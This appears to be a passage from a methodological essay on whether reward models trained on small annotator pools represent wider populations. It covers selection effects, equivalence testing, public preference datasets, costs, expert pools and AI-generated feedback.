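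High agreement between annotator pools does not show that either represents the population, because the same recruiting method may have missed the same people each time. The replication should therefore next test the reward model's predictions on held-out annotators and compare its accuracy with a human baseline. On an item that divides the population 70/30, one random person predicts another's choice 58% of the time. The majority of three people predicts it 61% of the time and the majority of nine 66%, while the best single score, which always favors the more popular choice, would reach 70%. A reward model that matches the accuracy of one random person may still be much less accurate than a larger group could be.

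The analysis should include a term for each annotator and each item. *Assessing method agreement for paired repeated binary measurements administered by multiple raters* (2018) found in simulations that leaving out the annotator term caused too many false positives. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of models that allow for disagreement, reports that the most successful ones use partial pooling, the same idea as the shrinkage described earlier, and that this helps them generalise to new annotators. The developer should also publish the spread of accuracy across annotators, because Lowmanstone and colleagues found larger errors for annotators who often disagree with others.

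### How selection enlarges small differences

Two reward models can agree on almost every item and still produce noticeably different language models. Suppose each response has a quality q and a length x, uncorrelated and both measured in standard deviations from the average. The reward fitted to one pool of annotators is q + 0.1x, and the reward fitted to the other is q − 0.1x. The two rewards correlate at 0.98 and rank 94% of random pairs in the same order.

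Suppose each system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest reward. The first system's responses will be longer than the second's by 0.11 standard deviations if each picks from 2, 0.35 if each picks from 16, and 0.60 if each picks from 500. The gap grows because picking from more responses selects more strongly for everything that raises the reward, including the small part on which the pools differ.

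The effect is much larger when the answers don't differ in quality. If 200 of the candidate answers to an arithmetic question are correct and equally good, the longest of them scores highest under the first reward and the shortest scores highest under the second. On average, the lengths of these two answers will differ by about 5.5 standard deviations. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, since it keeps shifting the language model towards higher-scoring responses.

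Random items are a poor way to find such differences. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) reports that random samples often miss meaningful disagreements between reward models, and it instead tests the models on pairs chosen for large disagreement. Its rankings of reward models were stable with only five such pairs per comparison. These pairs can show what the pools disagree about, but measuring how often the disagreement matters still requires a random sample.

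Finally, the developer has to train language models on the rewards, using several seeds and keeping the starting model, prompts and optimisation strength the same. Held-out annotators then choose between responses from a system trained on a small pool's reward and one trained on a large pool's reward. To judge whether the systems are equally good, the developer needs each annotator's win rate as well as the overall split, which could be even because half of the annotators prefer the first system 70% of the time and the other half prefer the second just as often.

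### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose two populations differ by 10 percentage points in how often they choose the shorter response. A developer samples three people from each and collects 1,000 comparisons per person. With τ = 0.15, the standard error of the difference is 0.12, and a standard significance test would miss the real difference about 87% of the time because the developer sampled so few people.

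Evaluations are often too small to detect modest differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the most common design at a major language-processing conference, three people judging 100 items, could reliably detect only very large differences, of about a fifth of the rating scale or more. In the first run of a recent study by Jha, one language model agreed with crowdworkers 3.2 points more often than with experts, but the 95% interval included zero. With twice the sample, the difference was 5.2 points and the interval excluded zero.

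To support a claim of sameness, the developer needs an equivalence test. This starts with a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The developer concludes that two pools are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. (This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end.) If there is truly no difference and each person makes 50 comparisons, an 80% chance of passing requires these numbers:

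| Margin | Annotators per pool |
|---|---|
| ±10 points | 47 |
| ±5 points | 186 |
| ±3 points | 515 |

The developer must fix the margin before collecting the data. Otherwise, once they have seen a difference of 4 points, a margin of 5 will look sensible. Jha wrote down a similar rule before comparing the experts' and crowdworkers' rankings of language models. If the rankings agreed closely enough, he would report that and stop, rather than add more models to look for a change.

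When only a loss matters, a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, is more suitable. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide whether a language model can take one person's place on a panel of annotators. By default, it allows the panel's disagreement to rise by up to 10%. If the panel's agreement is 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it may fall to 0.34. Because this margin is proportional to disagreement, it is stricter on tasks where people agree more.

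A developer could use the same test for a reward model, because the model's scores imply a choice on every item. But the test doesn't account for who gave each label, and its statistical guarantee depends on having many items, not many annotators. A reward model trained on labels from three people could easily pass when tested on labels from the same three. To draw conclusions about anyone else, the developer would also have to resample annotators.

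### Which public datasets would do

Few public datasets allow any of this. A suitable one would have persistent annotator identifiers, many choices per person and several people per item.

| Dataset | What it offers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | people's own conversations with language models | one participant per conversation |
| HelpSteer2 | several annotators per response | no annotator identifiers |
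| HelpSteer3 | up to three individual preferences per item | disputed items removed |
| MultiPref | 227 annotators with identifiers, four per item | few comparisons per small pool |
| DICES-350 | 123 people who all rated the same 350 conversations | safety ratings, not choices |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons, many per person | no planned repeats among its listed features |

Jha could not use PRISM or HelpSteer2 to compare annotator pools. A developer can still use PRISM to leave people out of training, but not to check whether two people disagree about the same pair. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that HelpSteer2 originally gave only average scores and that a later update added individual annotations. The update is an improvement, but it has no identifiers, so nobody can tell which annotations came from the same person.

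NVIDIA lists 40,476 items in HelpSteer3. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the developers excluded items on which even the three closest annotations differed widely, because they thought the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something. That may be sensible for training, but it removes much of the disagreement that a replication has to measure.

MultiPref would support a modest version of the study, since *RE-PO* (2025) confirms that the dataset identifies its annotators. A researcher can build each pool by adding all of one annotator's judgments at a time until the pool is large enough, much as *ResponseRank* (2025) did to create smaller training sets. But annotators average about 184 judgments each, so a pool of three would have only about 550.

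DICES-350 is useful for estimating how much people differ because every annotator rated every conversation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has far more annotators (2,296) and measures how much they disagree. It recruited people who had already completed at least 100 tasks on the survey platform Prolific, so they may not resemble ordinary users.

Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues' dataset, is the strongest candidate for a larger replication. More than 2,500 of its sets of responses have judgments from at least ten people each, and the annotators come from five countries. Researchers could split one country's annotators into separate pools, plot agreement against pool size, and then test each reward model on people from another country. They would still have to collect new data for the repeats, the later date and the comparison of trained systems.

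### The objection about cost

Recruiting hundreds of people costs more than asking three to keep going. If recruiting and training a person costs as much as C comparisons, the cheapest design for a given precision has each person make

n = √(C × σ²/τ²)

comparisons. With C = 100 and the earlier variances, n is about 32, and the developer needs 127 people for an interval of ±3 points. The total cost is equivalent to about 16,800 comparisons, against 107,800 if each person makes 1,000.

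A large developer could afford the full design with ordinary annotators. Assuming, for illustration, one minute per comparison and $20 an hour, 140,800 comparisons would cost about $47,000 in wages. Experts would cost more. *PriorProof* paid $1,500 per completed set of questions, and at that price the test group of 116 experts alone would cost $174,000. A developer who cannot pay for this can still make the narrower claim that the reward model describes the people who trained it.

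### When a small expert pool is the right choice

A developer may deliberately choose a small pool of experts because the target is a written standard rather than a population's taste. If the standard is that a legal summary must not contain claims missing from the source, surveying the public would only add errors. The experts need to apply the standard correctly.

This can require very few people. Suppose experts apply a standard correctly 95% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between experts. Under the sample-size formula, an interval of ±3 points then requires 8 experts with 50 comparisons each, or 5 with 200 each. The interval for the 8 experts widens to about ±3.6 points when it accounts for the developer having to estimate the standard deviation from those 8 people.

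The developer has to show that the differences between experts are that small. A second group of experts, who have seen the written standard but have never spoken to the first group, should judge the same items. If the two groups agree without talking to the developer, the agreement comes from the written standard. If they agree only after that conversation, part of the standard is still unwritten. Hiring experts is not enough, since the two experts on each MultiPref item disagreed about half the time. The three people whom *PriorProof* kept did much better on a narrow question, matching the majority on 33 to 35 of 36 repeated judgments, though each had helped to form that majority.

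Even perfect agreement shows only that the experts can apply the standard. More annotations under the same standard cannot show whether it is a good standard for the people it affects.

### AI feedback moves the question

Another objection is that language models can now make the comparisons, which would remove the need for annotators. The models are often more consistent than people. In *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of 300 items, while people agreed on close to 80%.

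That consistency varies with the question and the format. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had four language models label the same 2,400 responses. They agreed almost perfectly on what kind of answer each response gave, but their agreement beyond chance was lower on whether the sources supported every claim. Jha's three models reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of items when he swapped the order of the two responses. Language models also can't always replace a human annotator. In Omar and colleagues' tests, they passed as a replacement for one person in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 with the best prompt for each.

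Agreement among language models is weak evidence about people, because the models may share the same leanings, as the 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' study did. If one model makes a million comparisons under one list of principles, the choices reflect the views of whoever wrote the list and whoever shaped the model. As evidence of what a population wants, those comparisons are therefore closer to the work of one annotator than of a million.

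A developer can test whether it matters who writes the principles by asking several independent groups from the target population to write them for the same task. Each group's list then takes the place of an annotator in the variance formula. If reward models trained under different lists give nearly the same reward gaps, and those gaps predict the choices of held-out people, it matters little who wrote the principles.

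### What would vindicate a small pool

One successful pool of three annotators proves little, because its members may happen to have typical tastes. The design above therefore includes 29 such pools. The developer would train a reward model on each one and compare its accuracy on the 116 held-out annotators with that of the models trained on pools of 100. If all 29 fell short by less than 3 points, even after allowing for sampling error, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of similar pools would fail, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

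Held-out annotators comparing the trained systems would also have to choose the small-pool system between 45% and 55% of the time, with the whole 90% interval inside that range. If the systems are truly equal and τ is 0.15, a test with about 93 annotators making 50 comparisons each would have an 80% chance of showing this, so the test group is large enough. The individual win rates should also show no sizeable group that clearly prefers the large-pool system.

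The 29 pools contain 87 people, nearly as many as the sample-size formula requires for a single good estimate. Testing whether a pool of three is enough therefore costs about as much as hiring the full sample. Afterwards, the developer can save money by hiring only three people from the same population for each new batch of the same kind of task, until a later check shows that their choices no longer match everyone else's.
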